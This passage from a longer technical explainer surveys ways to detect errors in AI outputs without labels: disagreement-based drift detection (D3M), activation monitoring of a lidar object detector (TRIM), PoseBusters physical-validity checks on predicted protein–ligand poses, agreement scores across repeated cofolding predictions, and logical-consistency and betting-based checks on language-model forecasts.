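The flags were useful once people looked at them together. Random transmission errors would have been scattered around the world, but these flags came from one region in one season, while readings elsewhere were normal. This pattern suggested a common cause, but could not show whether it was the instrument or the atmosphere. Because the team had kept the flagged values, they could later reprocess them with profiles for lower ozone. Weather datasets also keep suspect values. Dunn's *HadISD* describes tests that flag such values instead of deleting them.

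### Detecting decline from disagreement

A vision model may produce the right output from an unusual input. Ferreira and colleagues argue that an input's familiarity doesn't reliably show whether it is safe, so engineers should judge monitors by whether they detect wrong outputs. A pedestrian detector trained in summer may still recognise people in winter coats. But if a dog crosses the road and the model has no category for dogs, it cannot label the dog correctly.

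D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, is meant to distinguish harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. The last layer of its model represents many slightly different versions of the model, which should mostly agree on familiar inputs. If they disagree much more on new inputs, the model is probably less reliable.

The calculation compares each sampled version with the main model on a batch of *m* inputs. If *ŷ*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is version *k*'s answer to input *i*, and *ȳ*ᵢ is the main model's answer, the score is the highest disagreement rate among the versions:

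*φ* = max over *k* of (number of inputs with *ŷ*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ *ȳ*ᵢ) / *m*.

Before release, engineers calculate this score for many batches of familiar data. After release, D3M raises an alarm if a new batch scores higher than, say, 90% of those batches. If the data have not changed, this should happen about 10% of the time, so engineers can choose the false alarm rate in advance.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where the model was known to perform worse on the new data. The table shows the share of tests in which D3M raised an alarm, with the false alarm rate on familiar data kept below 10%.

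| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| New collection of small everyday images | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph node slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results varied considerably between runs. For heart disease with 50 inputs, the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. An older method, Detectron, detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the changes with 50 inputs, but it needs the original training data and must train more models while the system is in use.

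D3M also has to avoid alarms about harmless changes. In a hospital test, the researchers trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy barely changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients from other age groups to the test data, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

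A 10% false alarm rate is still high for continuous use, because most alarms would be false unless the model deteriorated often. Engineers could use larger batches or a stricter threshold, but larger batches take longer to collect, and a stricter threshold detects fewer real declines.

D3M cannot detect some failures. Its mathematical guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. Suppose a new treatment saves patients who the model predicts will die, but the treatment does not appear in their records. The inputs look the same and the versions still agree, although their predictions are now wrong. D3M can also fail if the original model was poorly trained, because its versions may already disagree as much on familiar data as on new data. More inputs provably cannot solve this second problem. The proofs apply to an idealised form of D3M with two possible answers,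 so the practical version has weaker support.

### Reading a detector's internal activity

*TRIM* monitors each moment of driving instead of a batch. The researchers attached it to CenterPoint, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data, without changing the detector. For each channel in selected layers, TRIM calculates five statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A small neural network takes these statistics from four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has just missed an object.

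The researchers trained this network on labelled driving scenes. A frame counted as an error if CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, meaning that it placed no object of the right type within three metres of that road user. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) counted as errors.

TRIM's AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. The researchers think this is because crowded scenes give the detector more objects to miss but also more chances to find one with high confidence.

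Engineers can choose how many errors TRIM should catch by changing its threshold. The first two columns below come from the paper, and the others are calculated from those two and the number of errors in the test set.

| Recall | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Chance of an error after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 459 | 1,219 | 27% | 11% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 734 | 2,561 | 22% | 7% |
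| 90% | 0.642 | 826 | 3,275 | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 872 | 3,872 | 18% | 4% |

At 50% recall, an alarm multiplies the odds of an error by about 2, compared with 200 for the check in the earlier Bayes example. The data have two frames per second, so a car would get a false alarm roughly every two seconds even when the detector missed nothing. At 95% recall, an alarm raises the chance of an error only from 15% to 18%. A pass lowers it from 15% to 4%, but only 21% of frames pass.

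This is almost the reverse of a hard constraint, where a violation is conclusive evidence of an error but a pass is only weak evidence of correctness. The soft rule for disappearing objects in TorchQL had a precision of 63% but a recall of only 5%. That rule and TRIM were tested on different data and errors were counted differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, replacing such rules with TRIM would produce many unreliable alarms instead of a few fairly reliable ones.

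TRIM is still worth adding because it may catch errors that produce no contradiction a rule could detect. The TRIM paper recommends it as a supplement to other evidence, not as a standalone alarm. Its small network takes only 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, excluding the time to extract and summarise the detector's activity.

Engineers would have to combine the rule and TRIM carefully. If the car reacted whenever either one fired, TRIM's false alarms would make it brake constantly, but if it reacted only when both fired, it would catch no more errors than the rule alone. Ferreira and colleagues consider combined monitors promising but say the best combination is still hard to find.

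Developers could let a rule violation affect the car immediately, as model assertions can, and use TRIM to choose recordings for people to label. At 50% recall, 27% of the frames TRIM selects contain a missed object, compared with 15% of frames chosen at random. Labellers would find almost twice as many errors for the same work, and a false alarm from TRIM would take up a few minutes of their time instead of causing the car to brake.

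## Physical validity checks on predicted molecules

Chemistry provides stricter limits than road traffic, where a pedestrian can disappear behind a van at any moment. The length of a carbon–carbon single bond hardly varies between molecules, and atoms that are not bonded cannot overlap much. Chemists can therefore test an AI system's predicted molecules against these limits without relying on the system's past outputs, even for molecules that nobody has made yet.

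These checks are mainly used in docking, which predicts how a small drug-like molecule sits in a protein. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Chemists call the small molecule a ligand, and its position and shape in the pocket a pose. Traditional docking programs start from a known protein structure. Newer "cofolding" models, such as AlphaFold 3, start from the protein's sequence and a description of the ligand's atoms and bonds, and predict the protein's structure and the ligand's pose together.

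Researchers usually score a predicted pose by comparing it with an experimental one, typically from X-ray crystallography. If the ligand has *n* atoms other than hydrogen, and *d*ᵢ is the distance between the predicted and experimental positions of atom *i*, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) is

RMSD = √((*d*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *n*).

By convention, a pose counts as accurate if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon–carbon single bond is about 1.5 Å long. In *PoseBusters*, Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023) call the 2 Å limit arbitrary but common.

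The 2 Å test requires ground truth, which a drug designer does not have for a new molecule. It also averages over all the atoms, so it can miss impossible details. For example, the AI model Uni-Mol produced a pose with an RMSD of only 1.5 Å, but its bonds were too long. Buttenschoen and colleagues wrote a program, also called PoseBusters, to find such errors.

### What PoseBusters checks

The program calls a pose valid if it passes every check. The table lists the main ones.

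| Check | A pose passes if | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | its formula, bonds and mirror-image form match the intended molecule | the intended molecule |
| Bond lengths and angles | each is between 75% of its lower limit and 125% of its upper limit | the ligand |
| Flatness | the atoms of an aromatic ring, or around a carbon–carbon double bond, are within 0.25 Å of a shared plane | the ligand |
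| Internal clash | no two unbonded atoms are closer than about 70% of their minimum distance | the ligand |
| Energy | its energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule | the ligand |
| Distance to protein | every ligand atom is further from each protein atom than 75% of the sum of their radii | the ligand and the protein |
| Volume overlap | less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume overlaps the protein | the ligand and the protein |

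The limits on lengths, angles and internal distances come from distance geometry, which uses a molecule's bonds to work out the minimum and maximum distance between each pair of atoms. The distance check uses van der Waals radii, which describe how closely unbonded atoms normally approach each other. Carbon's radius is 1.7 Å, so two unbonded carbon atoms normally stay about 3.4 Å apart, and the check flags any pair closer than 2.55 Å. The volume check first shrinks the radii to 80% so that ordinary close contact does not count as overlap.

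PoseBusters' tolerances are generous. It accepts carbon–carbon single bonds from about 1.1 to 1.9 Å long, so a single bond as short as a triple bond (1.2 Å) would pass. The energy check is even looser. PoseBusters' *User API examples* include a molecule with unacceptable bond lengths and angles that passes this check because its energy is only three times the average.

The PoseBusters documentation also describes three modes that need different inputs. The "mol" mode runs 12 tests on the ligand alone. The "dock" mode runs 22 tests on the ligand and the protein. The "redock" mode adds six tests that use an experimental structure of the ligand. They load this structure, calculate the RMSD between it and the prediction, and compare its formula, its bonds and two aspects of its three-dimensional arrangement with the prediction's.

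Only the RMSD test requires the ligand's experimental position. The comparisons of formula, bonds and arrangement require only the molecule's identity, which the user already knew when requesting the prediction. A user who runs only the "dock" mode can therefore miss errors that are easy to find, such as wrong chirality, where part of the predicted molecule is the mirror image of what it should be. Mirror-image molecules can have very different effects in the body. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports wrong chirality in 16% of predictions from four leading cofolding models.

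A pass can also mean that a check had nothing to test. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) ran the "dock" mode on poses in a cut-out of the protein that contained no water and no cofactors (metal ions and other molecules that accompany a protein). Six of the 22 tests look for clashes with water or cofactors, so they could not fail. Two more test only whether the files load, which leaves 14. The omission could matter because a cofactor lies within 4 Å of the ligand in about 45% of the complexes that Buttenschoen and colleagues collected for their own benchmark.

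### Accurate poses that failed in 2023

Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five AI docking methods and two classical programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina. They began with the Astex Diverse set, a standard collection of 85 ligands in high-quality experimental structures. The percentages below were converted to numbers of ligands, out of 85, to calculate the last column.

| Method | Type | Accurate | Accurate and valid | Share of accurate poses that were invalid |
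|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | AI | 72% | 47% | 34% |
| Gold | classical | 67% | 64% | 5% |
| TankBind | AI | 59% | 5.9% | 90% |
| AutoDock Vina | classical | 58% | 56% | 2% |
| Uni-Mol | AI | 45% | 12% | 74% |

DiffDock had the best score until poses also had to be valid, when both classical programs scored higher. TankBind placed 50 of the 85 ligands accurately, but only 5 of those poses were valid. Most failed checks reflected real errors, which a pose can contain even when it is within 2 Å of the experimental one. TankBind often got the three-dimensional arrangement of bonds wrong, Uni-Mol got bond lengths wrong, and EquiBind tended to place the ligand where it clashed with the protein.

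Classical docking programs rarely fail these checks because their designers built the constraints in. The programs rotate parts of the ligand around its bonds without stretching the bonds, and they penalise clashes. Passing the bond-length check is therefore no evidence that such a program's pose is right, since a wrong pose would pass too.

A second test, on 308 complexes released since 2021 that the AI methods had not trained on, shows how much the checks can miss. AutoDock Vina's poses were both accurate and valid in 58% of cases and Gold's in 55%, against 12% for DiffDock, the best of the AI methods. Apart from a few clashes with the protein, the classical programs passed nearly all the validity checks. So most of their failures, which made up over 40% of their poses, were physically possible but in the wrong place.

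The researchers also tried to repair invalid poses by keeping the protein fixed and moving the ligand's atoms to lower its energy. They estimated the energy with a force field, a set of formulas for the forces between atoms. This made many of the AI poses valid. In one case it flattened the rings, shortened a bond and reduced the RMSD from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. But DiffDock still did worse than the classical programs, since small adjustments cannot move a ligand from the wrong pocket to the right one. Repair can therefore remove the violations while leaving the ligand in the wrong pocket, so it makes sense to record any violations before repairing a pose.

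AI methods have since overtaken the classical programs. *PoseX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods, including on 718 recent complexes that tested whether a program could put a ligand back into its own protein structure. Among the methods told which pocket to use, the AI method SurfDock had a success rate of 78.0%, compared with 54.9% and 47.9% for the commercial physics-based programs Discovery Studio and Glide. Lowering the energy of the AI poses removed most clashes. Most cofolding models still made chirality errors, but Boltz-1x did not.

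### Tolerances and false alarms

The checks need generous tolerances because even good experimental structures break strict versions of these rules. Buttenschoen and colleagues cite a study by Verdonk and colleagues, who found clashes in 81 of 305 high-quality structures. A check that rejected every structure with such a clash would wrongly reject about 27% of them.

PoseBusters set limits that nearly all the experimental ligands in its two test sets satisfied. An earlier study set the energy ratio limit at 7, which about 95% of experimental ligands in the PDBbind database met. PoseBusters raised it to 100, which rejected only one ligand from each test set.

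Because the researchers used these test sets to choose the limits, a different collection gives a fairer estimate of the false alarm rate. *SAFR*, which describes a large set of computer-generated poses, reports that 1.71% of the experimental ligands in PDBbind failed PoseBusters. Some of those structures may contain real errors, so the false alarm rate could be lower. But crystallographers usually assume standard bond lengths when they fit a molecule to their data. This helps experimental ligands pass, so accurate predictions might fail more often.

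*Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) shows examples of accurate poses that PoseBusters wrongly rejected, in which the ligand was bound to a metal ion. An atom bound to a metal sits much closer to it than the van der Waals radii of neutral atoms would suggest, so PoseBusters reported a clash.

For example, the van der Waals radii of zinc and oxygen are about 1.4 and 1.5 Å, so a limit of 75% of their sum is about 2.2 Å. Oxygen often binds to zinc at about 2.0 Å, which would trigger a false alarm. The 2023 paper specifies smaller radii, based on chemical bonds, for the distance between a ligand and a metal ion. These would prevent the false alarm by lowering the limit to about 1.4 Å. Scarpellini and colleagues do not report how often such false alarms occur, but many proteins contain metal ions, so a chemist should look at these cases before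 discarding them.

### Models built to respect the constraints

Developers have since built physical constraints into AI models. Boltz-1 is a diffusion model, which starts with randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a structure. Boltz-1x is the same model with an added procedure that steers the atoms away from clashes and other physical errors during these steps.

The developers of Pearl, a cofolding model from Genesis Molecular AI, trained it partly on a large set of artificial complexes generated with physics-based methods. They also designed part of the network so that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with others on 702 structures published after June 2023. The table shows the results for one randomly chosen pose and for the best of five.

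| Model | One pose: accurate | One pose: accurate and valid | Best of five: accurate | Best of five: accurate and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-1 | 70.8% | 39.9% | 76.5% | 58.4% |
| Boltz-1x | 71.7% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 77.6% | 61.1% | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Pearl | 79.0% | 67.9% | 85.9% | 85.2% |

Steering reduced the share of accurate poses that were invalid from 44% for Boltz-1 to 3% for Boltz-1x. But accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Škrinjar and colleagues also found that Boltz-1x produced more valid poses than Boltz-1 but was no more accurate. Steering corrects details of a pose but rarely moves a misplaced ligand to the right place.

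Dobles and colleagues report that requiring validity lowered Pearl's score by only 0.7 points, and conclude that it generates almost exclusively plausible poses. That figure is for the best of five poses, so it shows that when Pearl produced an accurate pose in five attempts, it nearly always produced one that was also valid. For a single pose, the loss was 11.1 points, which means 14% of accurate poses were invalid. On 111 unpublished structures from the company's own drug projects, requiring validity lowered the single-pose score from 63.2% to 40.2%. PoseBusters therefore still caught many errors in Pearl's individual poses. A best-of-five score also assumes that someone can pick out the accurate pose, which requires the ground truth.

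Scarpellini and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Pearl, list 96.1% of its poses on these 702 structures as valid and cite the Pearl report as their source. This conflicts with the table above, where 79.0% of single poses were accurate but only 67.9% were both accurate and valid. At least 11.1% of those poses were therefore invalid, leaving at most 88.9% valid, so the figures cannot all come from the same poses and the same checks.

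Boltz-1x shows more clearly that validity checks catch few inaccurate poses once a model satisfies most of the constraints. In the tests by Scarpellini and colleagues, 95.9% of its poses were valid, but only 64.9% were both valid and accurate. Out of 1,000 poses, 310 would be valid but inaccurate, and 41 would be invalid. Even if all 41 were inaccurate, the checks would catch only 41 of the 351 inaccurate poses, a recall of 12%, and passing them would lower the chance that a pose was inaccurate only from 35% to 32%.

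The alarms would also be less reliable than they were for earlier models. If accurate poses failed the checks as often as the experimental ligands in PDBbind do, about 11 of the 41 alarms would be false.

The errors that remain depend on which constraints the developers included. On another benchmark, Scarpellini and colleagues found no wrong bond lengths or angles in the best of five poses from Boltz-1x, but 7.8% of those poses failed the flatness check for double bonds. They attribute this to how the steering procedure scores physical errors. Training or steering a model to pass a check generally makes the check less informative about that model, but a check the developers left out can still reveal errors.

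PoseBusters is also a poor indicator of whether a molecule is unfamiliar to a model. Škrinjar and colleagues tested four cofolding models on 2,600 protein–ligand systems and found that accuracy fell sharply when a system was unlike those in the training data, but validity hardly changed. Among accurate predictions, 67% were valid for the less familiar systems and 72% for the more familiar, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty.

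Even a valid pose within 2 Å of the experimental position can mislead a chemist. Dobles and colleagues show one in which Pearl placed a ligand 1.54 Å away and missed all its key interactions with the protein. In other examples, a ring faced the wrong way. A flipped ring can have correct bond lengths, lie flat and avoid clashing with other atoms, so it can pass these checks.

### Agreement among repeated predictions

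A cofolding model can generate many poses for the same ligand and protein, and comparing them can reveal wrong poses that are physically possible. If there is only one correct pose, two predictions more than 4 Å apart cannot both be within 2 Å of the experimental pose, so at least one is inaccurate. Agreement between predictions can also be evidence that they are right.

*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) examines 13,396 sets of 25 poses from seven models. The average distance between poses was 0.30 Å in sets where every pose was correct and 3.11 Å in sets where every pose was wrong.

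To turn this pattern into a score, the researchers compare each pose with its three closest neighbours in the set. Let *δ*ᵢₘ be the RMSD between pose *i* and its *m*-th closest neighbour, *N* the number of poses and *T* a cutoff of 2 Å. The Concentration of Repeated Ensembles (CORE) score is

*S* = 1 − (1 / 3*N*) Σᵢ Σₘ min(*δ*ᵢₘ, *T*) / *T*,

where *i* runs from 1 to *N* and *m* from 1 to 3. Each distance adds a penalty between 0, for an identical neighbour, and 1, for a neighbour at least 2 Å away. The score is 1 minus the average penalty.

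Suppose 20 of the 25 poses form a tight group, each with its three closest neighbours 0.4 Å away, and the other five have no neighbour within 2 Å. Each of the 20 poses has an average penalty of 0.4/2 = 0.2, and each of the other five has a penalty of 1. The score is 1 − (20 × 0.2 + 5 × 1)/25 = 0.64. If all 25 poses were in the tight group, the score would be 0.8.

Broster and colleagues tested whether this score could predict if a model's top pose was correct. To select the top pose, they discarded poses that failed PoseBusters and took the remaining pose with the highest ipTM, the model's estimate of how well it has predicted the contact between ligand and protein. They counted this pose as correct if its RMSD was below 2 Å and it closely reproduced the experimental contacts. They excluded the sets with no valid pose, about 6% of the total.

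The CORE score had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for ipTM. Its main advantage was in finding failures. In the tenth of sets with the lowest CORE scores, 5.8% of top poses were correct, compared with 27.3% in the tenth with the lowest ipTM values. The difference was smaller in the highest-scoring tenths, where 96.1% were correct for CORE and 92.1% for ipTM.

The score applies to a whole set of poses and does not identify the best one. In about three quarters of the sets, the choice of pose could not affect correctness because the poses were either all correct or all wrong. In the remaining, mixed sets, the models' confidence helped only modestly. Before any filtering for validity, the pose with the highest ipTM was correct 61.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a randomly chosen pose.

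When all 25 poses were within 0.5 Å of each other, an average of 93% were correct. Comparing the poses could not have revealed the errors in the other 7% or so, just as asking a language model again does not help if it repeats the same wrong answer. PoseBusters could catch a wrong pose only if it was also physically invalid.

The CORE formula can also give a high score to poses that contradict each other. Suppose 13 poses form a tight group in one pocket and 12 form an equally tight group in another pocket, 10 Å away. At most one group can be correct, so at least 12 poses are wrong. But every pose has three close neighbours, so the score is as high as if all 25 had agreed. A user could also calculate the average distance between all pairs of poses, which would reveal the split. This simpler measure did nearly as well as CORE overall, with an AUROC of 0.848.

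Agreement among a model's poses would become a less useful signal if models learned to represent how ligands move. An experimental structure usually shows one arrangement, but a real ligand may switch between several. Broster and colleagues point out that a better model might reproduce this variety, and its poses would then differ even when all were realistic. That model would get a lower CORE score than one that produced the same pose 25 times.

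## Logical consistency across related questions to a language model

Two predicted poses of the same ligand can contradict each other because they answer the same question. Answers to different questions can also contradict each other if the questions are logically related. A tester can therefore check a language model's answer to a question that nobody can answer yet, such as a forecast for 2035, by asking related questions and testing whether the answers are consistent.

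The table lists six ways to do this. P(A) is the probability the model gives to statement A.

| Check | What the model is asked | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A, and not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A in two wordings | both answers are equal |
| Consequence | A, and a B that must be true if A is | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conjunction | A, B, and both together | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
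| Conditional | A, B if A is true, and both together | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Change over time | a running total for several years | later forecasts are no lower |

Fluri and colleagues, for example, asked whether more than half of the US Senate would be women in 2035, and separately whether half or fewer would be. They also asked how many people would have climbed Mount Everest by various years, a total that cannot fall. For the conditional check, suppose a model gives a 0.3 chance that the US will pass a certain law by 2028, and a 0.7 chance that Canada will pass a similar law if the US does. It must then give a 0.21 chance that both will.

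These constraints hold strictly only if the questions are related exactly as intended. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes an example question whose title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but whose detailed rules count landings until the end of 2030. If someone wrote the negation from the title alone, a landing in mid-2030 would make both the original statement and its negation true, and their correct probabilities would sum to more than 1.

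### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and each probability is the price in dollars of a contract that pays $1 if the corresponding statement is true. A trader who sells one of each contract collects $1.10. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents either way. If the prices summed to less than $1, the trader could make a guaranteed profit by buying both contracts.

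This check works for any set of related questions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities allows no guaranteed profit from bets exactly when at least one probability distribution fits them all. A program can search for the most profitable combination of bets, so the tester doesn't need a separate formula for each kind of relation.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure inconsistency by this profit, with the total stake limited to one contract. In the example, the trader would sell half a contract of each kind and make 5 cents. The profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent, which here means lowering each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45.

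Paleka and colleagues use a different version, in which prices move as the trader trades. If *p* is the probability of the event and *q* that of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the score is −2 ln(0.548 + 0.447), or about 0.010. The paper counts scores of 0.01 or more as violations, so this example barely qualifies. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.10, but their score is 0.057 because the same gap scores higher when forecasts are near 0 or 1.

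The paper's second measure, which it calls frequentist, asks whether the mismatch is too large to be noise. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and counts how often the event occurs. For a negation pair, the score is

*v* = |*p* + *q* − 1| / √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)),

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The example scores 0.143, just above the limit of 0.129, which such a forecaster would exceed only about 1% of the time.

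### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

The chess experiment described earlier rotated and mirrored artificial positions without pawns. Fluri and colleagues also ran three checks on positions from a database of real games. Playing the only legal move should not change Leela's score for a position, and neither should playing the move that Leela recommends, apart from small changes as the game nears its end. Swapping White's and Black's situations should not change the score of the player to move. The table shows how often the scores, on the scale from −1 to 1, differed.

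| Check | Positions | Differ by over 0.05 | Differ by over 0.25 | Differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and mirroring | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some affected play. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before scoring reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

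The language models were much less consistent. The forecasting test used 380 questions in 1,220 variants. The researchers ran each query several times and took the median answer. They then scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

| Check | Sample | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 pairs | 52.6% | 10.9% |
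| Paraphrase | 104 questions in four wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 50 questions for five years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 sets of four questions | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last check, Bayes' rule, requires P(A if B) × P(B) to equal P(B if A) × P(A). Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks like this one may continue to expose errors as models improve. But the Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, while a negation pair must be off by 0.2. The high rate of strong violations for Bayes' rule therefore partly reflects a stricter threshold.

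They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five questions and could be chance, but there was no sign that reducing negation violations had reduced the other kinds.

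For the bail test, the researchers took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered versions of each, for example by adding earlier crimes or changing the charge from a misdemeanour to a felony. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. The researchers attribute this low rate to the simplicity of the data, since a model can apply a consistent rule to a handful of facts. A consistent rule can still be a bad one, since a model that refused bail to everyone would have had no violations.

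In a second legal test, a smaller model predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

### Results from newer models

Models newer than 2023's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 still contradict themselves. Paleka and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini violated the negation check on more than half of question pairs, although they used a lower threshold for counting a violation than the 2023 study did.

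Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, the model answered 14 such questions, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two adjacent ranges but 0.82 to the combined range.

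The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The probabilities in a negation pair would sum to 1.004 at a profit of 0.002 and to about 1.4 at a profit of 0.199. All the newer and stronger models were less consistent than GPT-OSS-120B.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so randomness explains little of its inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. Adding that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, made the forecasts less consistent, and some remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. When the researchers asked all 14 questions in one query, the inconsistency almost disappeared.

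*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checked whether models gave bitcoin ending 2026 above $220,000 no higher a probability than its ending above $200,000. It also checked the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as different teams winning the same competition. Most models did very well on both checks. This may be because all the outcomes in each check belonged to one event, and a model that forecasts them together can easily make their probabilities consistent.

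How testers obtain a probability also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gave models 160 texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The table shows how far the two probabilities were from summing to 1 across the 480 pairs.

| Model and method | Average distance from 1 | "No" to both questions | "Yes" to both questions |
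|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of "yes" as its first word | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability written in its answer | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

The two methods produced opposite errors for the same model, so the method as well as the model may cause a violation. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off and cite a study in which GPT-5 was almost perfectly consistent on pairs of opposites.

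The checks also showed a bias in Jev without using any correct answers. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, so the average probability for a label should be one third. Jev's average was 0.38, so it gave too much probability to "yes" overall.

### Consistent forecasts that contain no information

A model that answers 0.5 to every question always passes the negation check, although its answers carry no information about the world. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this but expect that passing many different checks would be hard without a consistent picture of the world. Their paper uses ten checks, and always answering 0.5 passes seven of them. This strategy fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and a longer version with two conditions. It also fails a check that P(A or B) equals P(A) plus the probability of B without A.

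A slightly more sophisticated model could pass all ten even if its answers carried no information about the world. It could assign every basic question a probability of 0.5, treat the questions as independent, and answer 0.25 when asked whether two unrelated events will both happen. In a similar example for their own test, Li and colleagues describe a model that always answers 1/3 when asked whether a label applies and 2/3 when asked whether it does not.

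Consistent forecasts can also be far worse than uninformative ones. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No one can guarantee a profit by betting against these forecasts, because they fit a probability distribution, even though it has nothing to do with real stocks. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, while a consistent forecaster who is certain and always wrong scores 1, the worst possible score.

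### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

A consistent forecaster can therefore be wrong by any amount. But real models don't usually answer 0.5 to everything, so consistency might still help to rank them by accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions that were resolved after the models were trained but before the study. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and had a language model generate 1,000 more from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote the related questions, and they used another language model query to reject sets that were not related as intended.

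They tested eight models, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on up to 5,000 sets of questions. They calculated the correlation between each model's inconsistency and its Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted inaccuracy perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't predict inaccuracy at all. The table uses their trading measure, and its first two rows average their results for individual checks.

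| Predictor of the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| The three checks that always answering 0.5 fails | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| The seven checks that it passes | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Total inconsistency on all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

On questions from forecasting sites, results on the conditional check had the strongest correlation with forecasting performance (0.92). On news questions, models that did better on the negation check tended to forecast slightly worse (a correlation of −0.36). The checks may differ because a cautious model can pass the easier ones by staying close to 0.5, but this doesn't help with conditional probabilities.

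This evidence is weaker than the highest correlations suggest. The analysis included at most 14 combinations of model and prompt, and several used the same model. With so few, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Inconsistency also predicted accuracy only slightly better than scores on an exam unrelated to forecasting did. Paleka and colleagues agree that part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

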